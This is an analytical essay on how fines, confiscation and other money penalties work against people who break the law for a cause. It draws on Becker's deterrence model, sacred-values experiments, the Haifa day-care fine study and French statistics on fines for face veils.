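# Fines and forfeiture against people who break the law for a cause

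## How is a money penalty meant to deter, and what changes when the motive is not money?

A money penalty is any sanction that takes a person's money or property, or blocks its use. Fines are a familiar kind, but courts also award damages, keep bonds, confiscate property and freeze bank accounts. The usual reasoning is that people break the law when they gain from it, so a large enough penalty will stop them. This fits speeding, tax evasion and price-fixing well enough, but it fits less well when the offender is a pacifist who refuses military service, an activist who blocks a road over climate policy, an official who defies a court on principle, or a member of an armed group with a political programme. Courts use the same penalties on these people, even though their gain from the offence is not money.

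Ideological offenders break the law for a political, religious or moral cause, not for personal gain. They include civil disobedients, conscientious objectors and terrorists. *Civil Disobedience, Costly Signals, and Leveraging Injustice* (Lai, 2021) uses the philosopher John Rawls's definition of civil disobedience as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually aimed at changing a law or policy. *Punishing the Last Citizens?* (Coca-Vila, 2023) distinguishes civil disobedients, who act politically and strategically, from conscientious objectors, who privately break a particular law because obeying it would violate their deepest convictions, for example by refusing a blood transfusion or refusing to join the army. Terrorists use violence and usually hide until they have acted. These differences affect how a penalty works. People who protest openly are easy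 for the police to catch, while an objector who wants only to be left alone gains nothing from publicity.

The penalties differ as well, mainly in who gets the money and what fixes the amount.

| Penalty | What the person loses | What fixes the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Money that goes to the state as punishment for an offence | The court, within limits in the statute |
| Coercive fine | A sum that grows each day until the person obeys a court order, and then stops | How long the person holds out |
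| Damages | Money that goes to whoever the act harmed | The victim's loss, sometimes with a punitive addition |
| Costs order | Some or all of the other side's legal bill | The expense of the case |
| Restitution | The thing taken, or its value, which goes back to the victim | What the offender took or destroyed |
| Forfeited bond | A sum pledged in advance against a promise to a court | The figure in the pledge |
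| Confiscation | Property that the state takes for good, because it came from an offence or served one | The value of that property |
| Asset freeze | The use of money, though not ownership of it | Whatever the order can reach |

Judges impose coercive fines for civil contempt, which is disobeying a court order, to force compliance rather than to punish. The promise behind a forfeited bond is called a recognisance. A surety is another person who pledges the money and loses it if the promise is broken. Restitution and confiscation work best against offences that produce proceeds. A road blockade produces none, so a court can take little except equipment and campaign funds.

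A penalty can prevent an act through deterrence, because the person fears it, or through incapacitation, because the person no longer has the means to act, whether or not they fear anything. Prison is the standard incapacitating sanction, and Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, add the loss of a driving licence and of a firm's right to operate. They also explain that if the offender's gain exceeds any penalty the state can credibly threaten, sanctions do not deter, and only removing the offender reduces harm. Money penalties can incapacitate too, since a group with a frozen account cannot hire coaches or pay staff.

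A person facing a money penalty can obey the law, pay and keep breaking it, or refuse to pay. Only the first counts as deterrence. If the person refuses, the state must seize property, send them to prison or drop the matter. Once prison is involved, it is hard to attribute what happens next to the money penalty.

### Becker's rule, with two additions

Polinsky and Shavell trace the economic theory of punishment to Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham in the eighteenth century. They describe it as nearly dormant after that until 1968, when the economist Gary Becker published an article that put it in formal terms. In the reprint, Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person offends if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Criminals, on this account, have the same basic motivation as everyone else and face different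 benefits and costs. The expected utility of an offence is

EU = p·U(Y − F) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where p is the chance of conviction, F is the money value of the punishment, U is the person's utility function, and Y is the income from the offence, "monetary plus psychic". So the theory covered non-money motives from the beginning. One of the gains that Polinsky and Shavell mention is the utility a person gets from taking food from a cabin in the wilderness. For someone who is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average outcome matters to them, the rule shrinks to a line. The person offends when

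b > pF

with b standing for the benefit. Nothing here requires b to be money. It does require that some sum of money exists which the person would treat as its equal, and that assumption will cause trouble later.

The state can change two terms in the inequality, the chance of a penalty (p) and its size (F). Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance matters more, and shows that in his theory this implies offenders like risk. Open protesters often put p near 1 themselves, for example by sitting down in front of the police and waiting, so the state can raise the expected penalty only by raising F.

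Ideological offenders often have two things that a burglar lacks, and the rule needs a term for each. Let s be the share of the penalty that other people pay. Let v be the value that the offender gets from being penalised, through publicity or through the proof of sincerity that a penalty gives. Both arise only if the penalty lands, so both sit inside the bracket that p multiplies, and the person acts when

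b > p[(1 − s)F − v]

Suppose the act is worth 5,000 to the offender and the chance of a penalty is one half. If the offender gets no help with the fine and sees no value in being penalised, the fine deters only if it exceeds 10,000. If supporters cover 80 per cent, the offender's own expected cost is a tenth of the fine, so the fine must exceed 50,000. If the offender also values being penalised at 2,000 (v), the fine must exceed 60,000, even though the offender's belief in the cause is no stronger than in the first case.

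In the last case, a fine of 10,000 costs the offender 2,000 after supporters have paid their share, and being penalised is worth 2,000 to the offender, so the two cancel out. Any smaller fine leaves the offender with a net gain. The bracket is then negative, and better policing makes the offence more attractive because it raises p, the chance of receiving that gain. This is one route to backfire, which is an increase, caused by the penalty, in the penalised conduct or in support for it.

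The example holds s and v fixed while F changes, which is surely wrong in practice. Newspapers take more interest in a ruinous fine than in a small one, which can raise v. If v rises by 20 for every extra 100 on the fine, and supporters pay 80 of that 100, the rise in v offsets the 20 left for the offender to pay, and no fine is ever large enough to deter. But supporters who would find 8,000 towards a fine of 10,000 may not find 48,000 towards one of 60,000, and s falls as their money runs out. The algebra cannot show which effect is larger, because that depends on who the supporters are and what they can afford. The evidence on what happens when they pay therefore matters a good deal.

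### When the fine is larger than the person's wealth

Now suppose that the offender in the example owns only 8,000. A court can impose a larger fine, but it can collect at most 8,000. The expected fine is then at most half of that, or 4,000, which is less than the 5,000 that the act is worth, so no fine deters this person. Lawyers call someone in this position judgment-proof, meaning that they have too little reachable property for a larger money penalty to make any difference.

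*The Judgment Proof Problem*, economist Steven Shavell's 1986 analysis of accidents, shows that a person with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. In his model, when people must pay for any harm they cause, those with very low assets take no care at all, and care rises with wealth. Large firms can have the same problem. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it could lose only $100 million itself. Voluntary insurance does not fix this, since a person with $30,000 who bought full cover against the $100,000 liability would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have had to bear.

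Shavell writes about careless people, whereas ideological offenders act on purpose, but wealth limits deterrence in the same way. With the two extra terms included, a fine can deter only someone whose reachable wealth exceeds b/p + v. In the example, that threshold is 10,000, or 12,000 if the penalty is worth 2,000 to the offender. The share s that supporters pay doesn't affect the threshold. It raises the fine a court must set, but as long as supporters don't pay the whole fine, a large enough one still reaches the offender's own savings. A higher chance of a penalty does lower the threshold. If the police catch this person every time, it falls to 5,000, or 7,000 with the publicity, and someone with 8,000 can be deterred again, so making a penalty more certain can deter poor offenders even when raising the fine cannot.

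The example makes the doubtful assumption that the offender is risk-neutral, meaning they would mind losing their last 8,000 no more than a rich person would mind losing 8,000 out of a million. Most people would mind far more. If losing everything feels to this offender like losing 12,000, the expected cost is 6,000 and a fine deters after all. The conclusion that no fine deters is therefore safe for people who have almost nothing or have put their assets out of reach, but less certain for people with modest savings and a home.

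Offenders can put their wealth out of the state's reach without much difficulty. Polinsky and Shavell list hoarding cash, transferring assets to relatives or related legal entities, and moving money offshore. Many other offenders are too poor to pay. Becker cites a 1960s study in which about half of the people convicted of misdemeanours (less serious crimes) could not pay their fines. He proposes instalments for those who can pay slowly and prison or other punishments for those who cannot pay at all. Polinsky and Shavell argue that the state should first raise the fine to the offender's entire wealth and use prison only if that still deters too little.

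Another remedy, used for risky businesses, is to require people to show assets or insurance before they start. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules can improve behaviour but can also exclude people with few assets who ought to be free to take part. That drawback would be more serious for protest than for trade, since requiring marchers to prove they can pay damages would keep poor people from marching.

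### What a fine does to someone it does not deter

Everything so far concerns the price effect, in which the penalty makes the act less worth doing. A penalty also has a budget effect, in which it leaves the person or group with less money to act with, even if they don't fear the penalty or weigh its cost.

Take someone so committed that no price would stop them, who can spend 30,000 a year on the cause. Their chance of a fine is one half each time, and the fine is 10,000. Each act then costs 5,000 on average, and the income carries six acts a year. Raise the fine to 15,000 and it carries four. The person is exactly as willing as before and does a third less. If supporters pay 80 per cent of the original fine, the average cost drops to 1,000 and the same income carries thirty acts. In general the number of acts a year is

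n = M / p[(1 − s)F − d]

where M is the yearly income and d is the money that each penalty brings in as new donations. If each fine of 10,000 brings in 2,000 in donations, on top of what supporters pay towards the fine itself, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the budget sets no limit. The term d is narrower than v. Fame and a clear conscience can make a penalty welcome, but they do not pay the next fine.

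The budget effect makes a money penalty a form of incapacitation, but a limited one. It depends on the state collecting the money, so an unpaid fine has no budget effect beyond the trouble of avoiding payment. The effect is also weaker when the activity costs less. A newspaper, a legal fund or an armed group that pays its fighters needs a steady income, while people who sit in a road need very little and can carry on with an empty bank account unless the state locks them up. A group short of money can also choose what to cut. If it cuts its leaflets and its office before its blockades, the fine reduces the lawful part of the campaign but not the offences.

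### Prices, sanctions and causes without a price

Becker saw no harm in calling a fine the price of an offence, since he thought six months in jail was just as much the "price" of stealing a car. Many lawyers think that this misses something. *Prices and Sanctions*, by the legal economist Robert Cooter (1984), drew the distinction that the literature still uses. A price is what a person pays for doing something permitted, and a sanction is what the law imposes for doing something forbidden. A parking charge and a parking fine may both be 50, but only the fine implies that the driver did wrong.

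A price and a sanction also call for different amounts. Cooter (1999) explains the difference in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*. A price should equal the harm, so that people who gain more than they destroy may go ahead and victims lose nothing. A sanction should exceed the offender's gain, so that nobody who weighs the consequences goes ahead. A sanction for theft is easy to set, because the court can take back the loot and add a further sum. A blockade produces no loot, so the court would have to know what the act was worth to the offender. Only the offender can testify to that, and may well say that no sum of money could match it.

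In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, the best fine is the harm divided by the chance of catching the offender, and anyone whose gain exceeds the harm should offend and pay. Few judges would accept the implication that an activist who values a blockade at more than the damage it does is behaving efficiently, as is a fanatic who values a bombing highly enough. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that some economists would exclude such gains from the calculation, in which case the state should deter much more of this offending, possibly all of it. Someone must therefore make a moral judgment about whether ideological offenders' satisfaction counts before the model can be used to set their fines.

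Coca-Vila reports one German view that political motives can remove the need for prevention, and another that they increase it because protest crime would spread if tolerated. He considers the first empirically questionable and the second at least plausible in the absence of evidence either way. He proposes convicting climate protesters but sentencing them more lightly than ordinary offenders, generally with fines or community service. The philosopher David Lefkowitz would instead impose fines without censure, large enough to demand a real sacrifice but not so large that they discourage almost all protest. Such fines are close to prices in Cooter's sense and are meant to limit the amount of disobedience.

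Some people will not accept that their cause has a money equivalent. Cooter describes this problem from the victim's side. A parent may be unable to make sense of being indifferent between a child and a sum of money, so no award can compensate for the child's death. Similarly, an offender may rank outcomes first by how well they serve the cause and consider money only to break ties, which economists call a lexicographic preference. For this person, b is larger than any pF, and the price effect is zero at every fine. Psychologists use the term sacred value for a commitment that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material goods, and have run experiments on whether people who profess one behave accordingly.

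Even someone who would never give up their cause for money can respond to fines, because 10,000 paid to a court cannot be spent on leaflets or on supporting a prisoner's family. They may switch from an expensive tactic to a cheaper one. If a campaign moves from motorway blockades to lawful marches after fines rise, that does not show that its members would abandon the cause for money.

### Why some offenders want the penalty

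So far, v has had a number but little explanation. Lai offers one from biology. A gazelle that leaps high when it spots a cheetah gives an honest signal of its speed, because a slow gazelle would do better to start running. A signal is reliable when those who lack the quality it is meant to show would lose too much by sending it. Political complaints are easy to make, and the public cannot easily tell which of a thousand causes deserves attention. People who break the law openly and accept the punishment show that they think their cause is worth it, and people with trivial or insincere complaints will not do the same. Lai argues that civil disobedience is effective because the sacrifice it requires makes it a reliable signal, and that this sacrifice comes mainly from state punishment.

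Lai argues that punishing justified disobedience is unjust, but a state that stops punishing it also removes what made it effective. He notes that refusing to arrest protesters is a known way to trivialise a movement, and that the suffragettes had to attack and spit at police officers to provoke arrest. This is decent evidence that some protesters see a penalty as a benefit, but it does not show that the penalty made the public believe them more. For that, Lai offers an argument but no measurements. Disruption and large numbers of protesters might explain the success of protest just as well. Lai grants that both may contribute but doubts that they are enough, because a movement must persuade people to join before it has those numbers.

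Lai thinks fines work poorly as such signals. They cost the rich almost nothing. Sympathisers can pay them, or a wealthy sponsor can pay for many offenders and even hire people to offend, in which case a willingness to be fined shows only that someone has money. A fine can also come to look like a fee, as if the protester had bought a ticket to a theme park. Lefkowitz suggests tying the fine to income or wealth, but this would solve only the first of these problems. Prison has none of them, since nobody else can serve the time and most people value their freedom about equally.

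If Lai is right, v should fall as s rises, because a fine is weaker proof of sincerity when other people pay more of it. An offender with 80 per cent of the fine covered should get little of that proof, but would still get publicity and whatever a crowd of small donors shows about public support (Lai allows that crowdfunding may show this). The 60,000 in the worked example is therefore probably near the top of the plausible range, because it assumes both generous supporters and the full value of the penalty.

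Accepting a penalty signals strong commitment only because the penalty deters people who care less. A heavier fine could therefore shrink a movement while making its remaining members more persuasive. A study that counted only arrests would show that the movement had shrunk, but not that its members had become more persuasive.

### Which observations would separate these accounts

Nearly all of these explanations fit an offender who pays the fine and keeps offending: a high b, generous supporters, an empty bank account, a sacred value, or a wish for publicity. Telling them apart requires a comparison in which only one of these factors changes.

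A suspended fine isolates the price effect. The person pays only if they offend again, so if offending falls while the fine is suspended, the cause can't be that the fine left them with less money. A seizure or freeze that will stay in place whatever the group does next isolates the effect of losing resources. Stopping won't get the assets back, so any fall in activity points to a lack of means. An ordinary fine combines both effects, so a drop in offending afterwards is weak evidence for either.

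A larger fine deters neither people with nothing to seize nor people who put their cause above any sum, so a study of poor offenders cannot tell the two apart. A study of offenders with substantial property that can be seized is able to. If they stop as the fine grows, the offense had a finite value to them. If they continue until the property is gone, with nobody reimbursing them and no audience to impress, the natural explanation is that they rank the cause above any sum. Such cases will be rare. Rich and poor offenders also differ in jobs, families and reputations, so the best evidence would come from following the same people while the fine changes.

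Signalling makes the most distinctive prediction, which is that less punishment should sometimes hurt the movement. Offenders who value the penalty will turn down a quiet settlement that an objector who only wants to be left alone will accept. They will also object when a stranger pays their fine, and try harder to get arrested when the police ignore them. Researchers can test Cooter's distinction by replacing a fine with a permit fee of the same amount, which changes the meaning of the payment but not its size. Becker's inequality predicts the same behaviour in both cases. If people behave differently, the condemnation attached to the fine affected their behaviour.

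## Does attaching money to a moral commitment weaken it or harden it?

On Becker's account, adding money to an offer should make people more willing to accept it, or at least no less willing. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested this on 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The study counted a value as sacred if the respondent refused to give it up however great the benefit to their people. Forty-six per cent of the settlers held the Land of Israel sacred, 54 per cent of the students held both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return sacred, and about 80 per cent of the refugees held the right of return sacred. The other respondents also opposed compromise but did not rule it out.

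The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for having to exchange something sacred for something secular, such as money. According to Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*, people facing one tend to become angry and disgusted, bargain less flexibly and pay little attention to costs and benefits. They react more calmly when both sides are sacred. For example, people are more willing to sell an organ when told it is the only way to save a life.

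In earlier laboratory experiments, which mostly gave North American undergraduates unrealistic scenarios, people changed their sacred values fairly easily. Ginges and colleagues report that this led to the claim that such values are only "pseudosacred", and that people will find a way to compromise once the consequences of refusing become too severe. If that is right, a large enough fine should get almost anyone to compromise.

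### Offers of money

Ginges and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three kinds of peace deal. The taboo deal required a painful compromise in return for peace. The sweetened deal added a material benefit. The symbolic deal added no material benefit, but the other side also gave up something it held sacred. The wording varied between groups, as in these two examples.

| Deal | Version for settlers | Version for students |
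|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem |
| Sweetened | The United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel also pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years |
| Symbolic | Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return | Israel also declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

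The symbolic concessions made no practical difference. Under the settlers' taboo deal, Israel would take in no refugees anyway, so the Palestinians were giving up a claim that had no practical value.

Among respondents who did not hold the disputed issue sacred, the sweetener reduced anger and support for violent opposition, as Becker would expect. Among those who did, it increased both. This happened in the experiments with settlers and students, and refugees who held the right of return sacred reacted the same way. In two of the six experiments, the sweetener was a life free of war or violence, with no payment, and it still backfired.

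The symbolic deal had the opposite effect on people with sacred values. It roughly halved the odds that students would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that refugees would say they felt joy at hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence by three-quarters. Respondents did not seem to think the symbolic deal was more likely to succeed, so they were probably responding to the concession itself.

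This is good evidence that money can make an offer more offensive, but weaker evidence that these people would refuse any sum. The treaties were hypothetical, and a billion dollars a year comes to only about $140 for each of the roughly seven million Israelis of the time. Each experiment tested only one added incentive, so it could not show whether a much larger sum would have angered people more or eventually won them over. But Scientific American describes a similar result among students at Indonesian religious schools, who became less willing to compromise on sharia when researchers offered a material incentive.

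### Threats of loss

People usually mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it, so threats might work where offers fail. *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) tested this with an online survey of 1,418 Iranians, 56 per cent of them living in Iran. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009), an earlier and much smaller survey, tested only an offer of money.

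In the larger survey, 14 per cent of respondents said that Iran should not stop developing nuclear energy however great the benefits, and the researchers classed them as holding the programme sacred. Every respondent then read about a deal in which both Iran and Israel would give up their nuclear energy programmes. In one group's version the United Nations would also pay Iran $40 billion, and in another's it would impose more sanctions if Iran refused. Respondents rated their approval of the deal from 1 to 6, and how angry they thought it would make the Iranian people.

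People who held the programme sacred approved of the deal less, and predicted more anger, when it came with a payment or a threat. Suspicion that the deal was a trick did not explain the difference. Dehghani and colleagues call this the first demonstration that material disincentives, like incentives, backfire.

That claim goes further than the data. The researchers found no significant difference between the payment and threat groups, so they merged the two before comparing them with people who had read the plain deal, and did not report a separate comparison for the threat. With only about 60 people per group among those who held the programme sacred, a threat could have had a noticeably weaker effect than a payment without the difference being statistically significant. The drop in approval was also marginal (p = 0.04 on a one-sided test), though the rise in predicted anger was clearer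 (p = 0.01).

Neither the money nor the threat made a difference to the other 86 per cent. Some already wanted the programme to stop. Others had said they would accept stopping it for a large enough benefit, but $40 billion did not noticeably increase approval in the group as a whole. Perhaps the sum was too small, or the scenario too remote for people to take seriously.

A second experiment asked 579 Iranians about nuclear weapons instead of nuclear energy. Thirteen per cent (75 people) held the weapons programme sacred, but payments and threats did not backfire. This doesn't establish that offering money backfires with only some sacred values, because the group was small and a direct test of the difference between the two experiments was inconclusive.

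Atran nonetheless writes in *The Devoted Actor* (2016) that both incentives and disincentives increase people's refusal to compromise on sacred values, citing the 2007 and 2010 papers. The 2007 experiments contained no threats, so the evidence on penalties comes from the merged group of Iranians in the 2010 paper.

Real sanctions are harder to interpret. Dehghani and colleagues point out that Iran enriched more uranium as sanctions grew, but other countries imposed the sanctions because of the enrichment, so the two would have risen together even if the sanctions had no effect. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. This shows that a state can bargain over something that some of its citizens hold sacred, but not that the 14 per cent changed their minds, since the government made the decision.

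Ginges and colleagues quote a former Israeli general on a case that looks more like defiance. In 2006, the Hamas-led Palestinian government was enduring an international boycott and leaving its own workers unpaid. The general thought it did so because refusing to recognise Israel was one of its core values. Hamas also had rivals and voters to consider, so its refusal could have been partly strategic.

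### What people do when the money is real

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) offered 43 adults in the United States money to sign statements that contradicted their own views. Participants first chose between 62 pairs of opposing statements, which ranged from trivial preferences, such as Coke or Pepsi, to belief in God and willingness to kill an innocent person. They could then name a price between $1 and $100 for reversing each answer, or refuse to sell it. For each answer on sale, they rolled dice to get a number up to 100. If the number beat their price, they earned that amount and had to sign a document containing the opposite statement.

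The average participant put 58.6 per cent of their answers up for sale, with individuals ranging from 8.1 per cent to 100 per cent. Most responses were either a price of $1 or a refusal to sell. People were least willing to sell statements about the sanctity of human life, especially children's lives.

Refusing cost very little, though. The final payment was the average across all items, so refusing to sell one answer rather than asking $1 for it lost a person only about 80 cents on average. Berns and colleagues argue that a higher limit would have made little difference, because few people named prices near $100. But the people who named prices were willing to sell, so their prices are weak evidence of what the people who refused would have wanted.

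Before the auction, the researchers had also asked participants whether any amount of money would persuade them to disavow each choice, in the case of God "for the rest of your life". For every pair of statements, more people offered to sell in the auction than had said yes to the hypothetical question. This suggests that a hypothetical refusal can overstate what someone will refuse when the money is real and the act is only a signature. It does not prove that people had exaggerated their commitment, because signing a piece of paper is a much smaller betrayal than giving up one's religion for life.

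Thirty-two of the participants read the statements in a brain scanner before they knew about the auction. Statements they later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, areas that earlier studies had linked to moral judgement and to recalling rules. Statements they later put up for sale produced more activity in parietal areas linked to weighing costs and benefits. Berns and colleagues conclude that people process sacred values as rules. Participants' own explanations are consistent with this. Six to 14 months later, they gave right and wrong as their reason for 73 per cent of the choices they had refused to sell, compared with 28 per cent of the others.

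The scans give reason to doubt that people calculate a price for every value, but they can't show that people will keep following a rule when they face a large fine. A person may follow a rule without calculating while the fines are small, then start calculating when they could lose their home. Brain activity is also uncertain evidence here because the same area can be involved in several kinds of thinking.

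The participants in *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* were closer to ideological offenders, since they supported an associate of Al Qaeda. They rated their willingness to fight and die at 6.61 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for other values, and they answered faster about the sacred ones. A later review, *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, interprets the accompanying brain activity as a sign that people deliberated less about costs, but cautions that such studies chose people because they were extreme. These ratings of willingness to fight cannot show how the same people would respond to losing money.

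### The day-care fine

The best-known experiment in which a fine backfired involved parents who collected their children late from day care, not people who broke the law for a cause. In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to fine parents who arrived more than ten minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels per child, or about $2.70, when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres added it to the monthly bill and removed the fine after 12 weeks.

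| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups doubled, from about 5 per cent of the total to about 10 per cent, and did not fall when the fine ended, but most parents still came on time.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations. Parents may have felt that a teacher who stayed late was doing them a favour they should not abuse, until the fine made it a service they could buy. In Cooter's terms, the fine would have turned a sanction into a price. Parents may instead have worried that a centre would eventually exclude their child, and taken the small fine as a sign that nothing worse would happen. Or lateness may have encouraged more lateness, because one more late parent causes little trouble when the teacher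 already has to stay. The data are not enough to determine which explanation is right, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

In a related experiment, the researchers paid people a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Some also received a bonus of 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. People with the smallest bonus did worse than everyone else, including those with no bonus. A small payment can therefore reduce performance even if larger ones don't. The same could be true of the peace deals, since each experiment tested only one sweetener.

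The parents in the day-care study were late for their own convenience, not for a cause, and any moral feelings they had about it, such as consideration for the teacher, gave them a reason to be on time. If the fine weakened those feelings, it removed a reason to obey. For ideological offenders, moral feelings are a reason to break the law, so a fine that weakened those feelings in the same way would reduce offending. Among the settlers and students, however, money seemed to harden moral commitment. Both results count as backfire, but the effects on moral commitment are opposite, so the day-care study does not support the claim that fines make activists more devoted.

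A fine could lead activists to offend more without making them care more about the cause. A protester who expects prison and receives a small fine learns that the penalty is lighter than they thought. Someone who has stayed at home out of respect for the law might start to see the fine as the price of taking part. In either case, withdrawing the fine might not restore their earlier caution.

### Does the day-care result hold up?

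Some researchers doubt the original study. Nick Brown, a critic of published research quoted in the blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), finds it hard to believe that the experiment took place exactly as described. He points out that the number of children at each centre never seems to change, although a reader replied that the published figure might just be the number enrolled. Brown also says that the economist Ariel Rubinstein tried to check the study with the centres' staff, but Gneezy and Rustichini had lost the list of names. Rubinstein, quoted by Econlib, complains more broadly that behavioural economists accept appealing results "without sufficient criticism".

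Gneezy and Rustichini responded by repeating the experiment in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). They again used ten centres and a fine of 10 shekels, but recorded each family separately and got the managers' permission for Rubinstein to call them. Lateness rose in the six centres with a fine, and rose again after the fine ended. The increase was greatest among families who had already been late most often. The repeat strengthens the original finding, though it comes from the same two researchers in a short report that promised a fuller analysis.

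By contrast, readers of the 2024 blog post discuss an online survey in which people imagined the day-care fine and said it would make them late less often. They expected to return to their old habits once it ended. But people may be poor judges of how a fine would change their behaviour, especially if the fine works by removing guilt they had barely noticed.

*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that fines reduced lateness in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris. From January 2013, the town's 32 after-school centres charged late parents €1 to €10 per quarter of an hour, depending on family income. Late pick-ups fell by about 40 per cent, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The 2012 figure is extrapolated from 11 centres because the others had destroyed their records or kept incomplete ones. At those 11 centres, late pick-ups fell from 271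 in the first five months of 2012 to 157 in the same months of 2013, although they rose at three.

Unlike the Haifa centres, the town consulted parents for a year, explained that lateness disrupted the staff's own family lives, and warned that it might exclude the children of persistent latecomers. It never carried out that threat, but parents could not assume that the fine was the worst that could happen. The French result therefore fits the idea that the Haifa fine had reassured parents, but can't confirm it, because the town made all these changes together and had no comparison group. The studies suggest that a small fine can backfire under some conditions, but they give no reason to expect this from fines in general.

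### From bribes to fines

Fining people for pursuing a cause differs from offering them money to give it up, because only defying the fine leaves them poorer. People who pay the fine and carry on are spending money on the cause, which they may regard as honourable, so they aren't making a taboo trade-off. The taboo applies to obeying to save money. Even then, people who give in to a threat can say that they had no choice, an excuse unavailable to someone who took a bribe. Fines may therefore provoke less outrage than bribes. But a threat from an opponent can also feel like an attack, and the Iranian survey doesn't show which effect is stronger.

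The auction could be changed to test this by giving participants $100 at the start and taking some back for each value they refused to sign away. They could end up with the same sums as in the original auction, but they would experience each refusal as a loss. Making each refusal cost much more than 80 cents would also show whether people who treat a value as a rule keep to it when doing so is expensive.

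People with deep commitments do seem to weigh whether some of their tactics will work. Atran describes a survey of 650 Israeli settlers about resisting the removal of their settlements. Their willingness to picket or block streets depended on how well they thought it would work, but their willingness to use violence did not. This gives some support to the idea that fines can change activists' tactics without changing their aims, although the survey measured expected success and not what the settlers stood to lose.

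The symbolic deals suggest another approach for courts and governments. A judge can acknowledge that a defendant acted sincerely, and a government can apologise for a past wrong or give protesters a formal hearing. These gestures are weaker than the concessions in the experiments, in which opponents gave up something they held sacred, and they may do little for protesters who want a change in policy. A negotiator could also present obedience as a way to protect something else the group values. Members who would refuse to end a blockade to avoid a fine might agree to end it so that the campaign could keep supporting prisoners' families. The same amount of money would be at stake, but they would be choosing between two moral obligations rather than giving one up for money.

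## How often do people accept the penalty and carry on?

There is no general figure for how often people break the same law again after a penalty. Police forces, ministries and campaign groups have counted such people, but each count covers one law in one place for a few years. Most counts begin only when an official first stops someone, so they omit people who quietly gave up before then.

The share of repeat offenders in police records can overstate or understate how often people carry on despite a fine. Suppose 1,000 people break a law on principle, and 800 stop when the state announces a fine. Police catch 100 of the 200 who carry on, 40 of them more than once. Repeat offenders then make up 40 per cent of the people in the police file, although only 20 per cent of the original group defied the fine. But 40 per cent is far too low as an estimate of how many people carry on after a first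 fine, because all 100 did and the police failed to catch 60 of them again.

Conviction counts also tend to combine people who pay the fine with people who refuse, often as part of the protest, and go to prison or have their furniture seized instead.

### French fines for covering the face

The case with the best figures is France's ban on covering the face in public, which police began to enforce on 11 April 2011. The law also applies to masks and balaclavas, but the debate behind it was about the small number of Muslim women who wear a full-face veil, or niqab. The maximum fine is €150, and a court can order a citizenship course as well or instead. Police may not remove a veil and can only check the woman's identity and report the offence. In its reply to the deputy Ciotti's written question *Condamnations prononcées en application de la loi n° 2010-1192* (2018), the justice ministry explained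 that French law does not recognise repeat offending for offences this minor, so the maximum stays the same however often a woman offends.

The interior ministry gave an early count in its reply to another deputy, Larrivé, in *Question écrite n° 2632*. Between May 2011 and November 2012, police made 506 checks on 305 people, four of them men. Seventy-eight of the 305, or 26 per cent, were repeat offenders. If the other 227 were each checked once, the 78 accounted for the remaining 279 checks, which is more than half the total and between three and four per person.

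A few women carried on despite being reported many times. In 2013 the Observatoire de la laïcité, a government advisory body on secularism, published an interior ministry review which found that police had stopped 423 fully veiled women and written 661 reports by the end of that April. Five of the women had at least ten reports each, including one with 29. Those five, about 1 per cent of the women, accounted for about an eighth of the reports.

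The longest yearly series comes from the ministry's reply to Meunier's *Question écrite n° 87855*. From April 2011 to August 2015, police and gendarmes made 1,623 checks on 908 women, which produced 1,546 fines and 77 warnings.

| Period | Fines | Fines per month |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April to December 2011 | 234 | 27 |
| 2012 | 332 | 28 |
| 2013 | 383 | 32 |
| 2014 | 397 | 33 |
| January to August 2015 | 200 | 25 |

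That is 1.7 reports per woman, not fines, because the ministry was counting the reports that officers write on the spot. Prosecutors or judges decide later what to do with them. Of the 302 cases on which prosecutors acted in the first year, 74 ended with only a formal reminder of the law. The average also doesn't show how many women reoffended. Most may have had one or two reports, or most may have had one and a few a great many, as in the earlier counts.

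*Rapport d'information* (Poletti, 2010) cites an interior ministry study from late 2009 that put the number of women wearing the veil at 1,900, including 290 on the overseas islands of Réunion and Mayotte. The 908 women equal 48 per cent of that number, but this doesn't show that half of the wearers carried on, because some of the 908 took up the veil after 2009, and some of the 1,900 may have worn it for years without meeting an officer who wanted to write a report.

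The 2013 review claims that half of an estimated 2,000 wearers gave up the veil during six months of official publicity before the ban took effect. If that is right, the largest effect in the case came before anyone had paid a fine. But the review doesn't explain how the ministry arrived at that proportion, and the ministry had reason to want its law to look successful.
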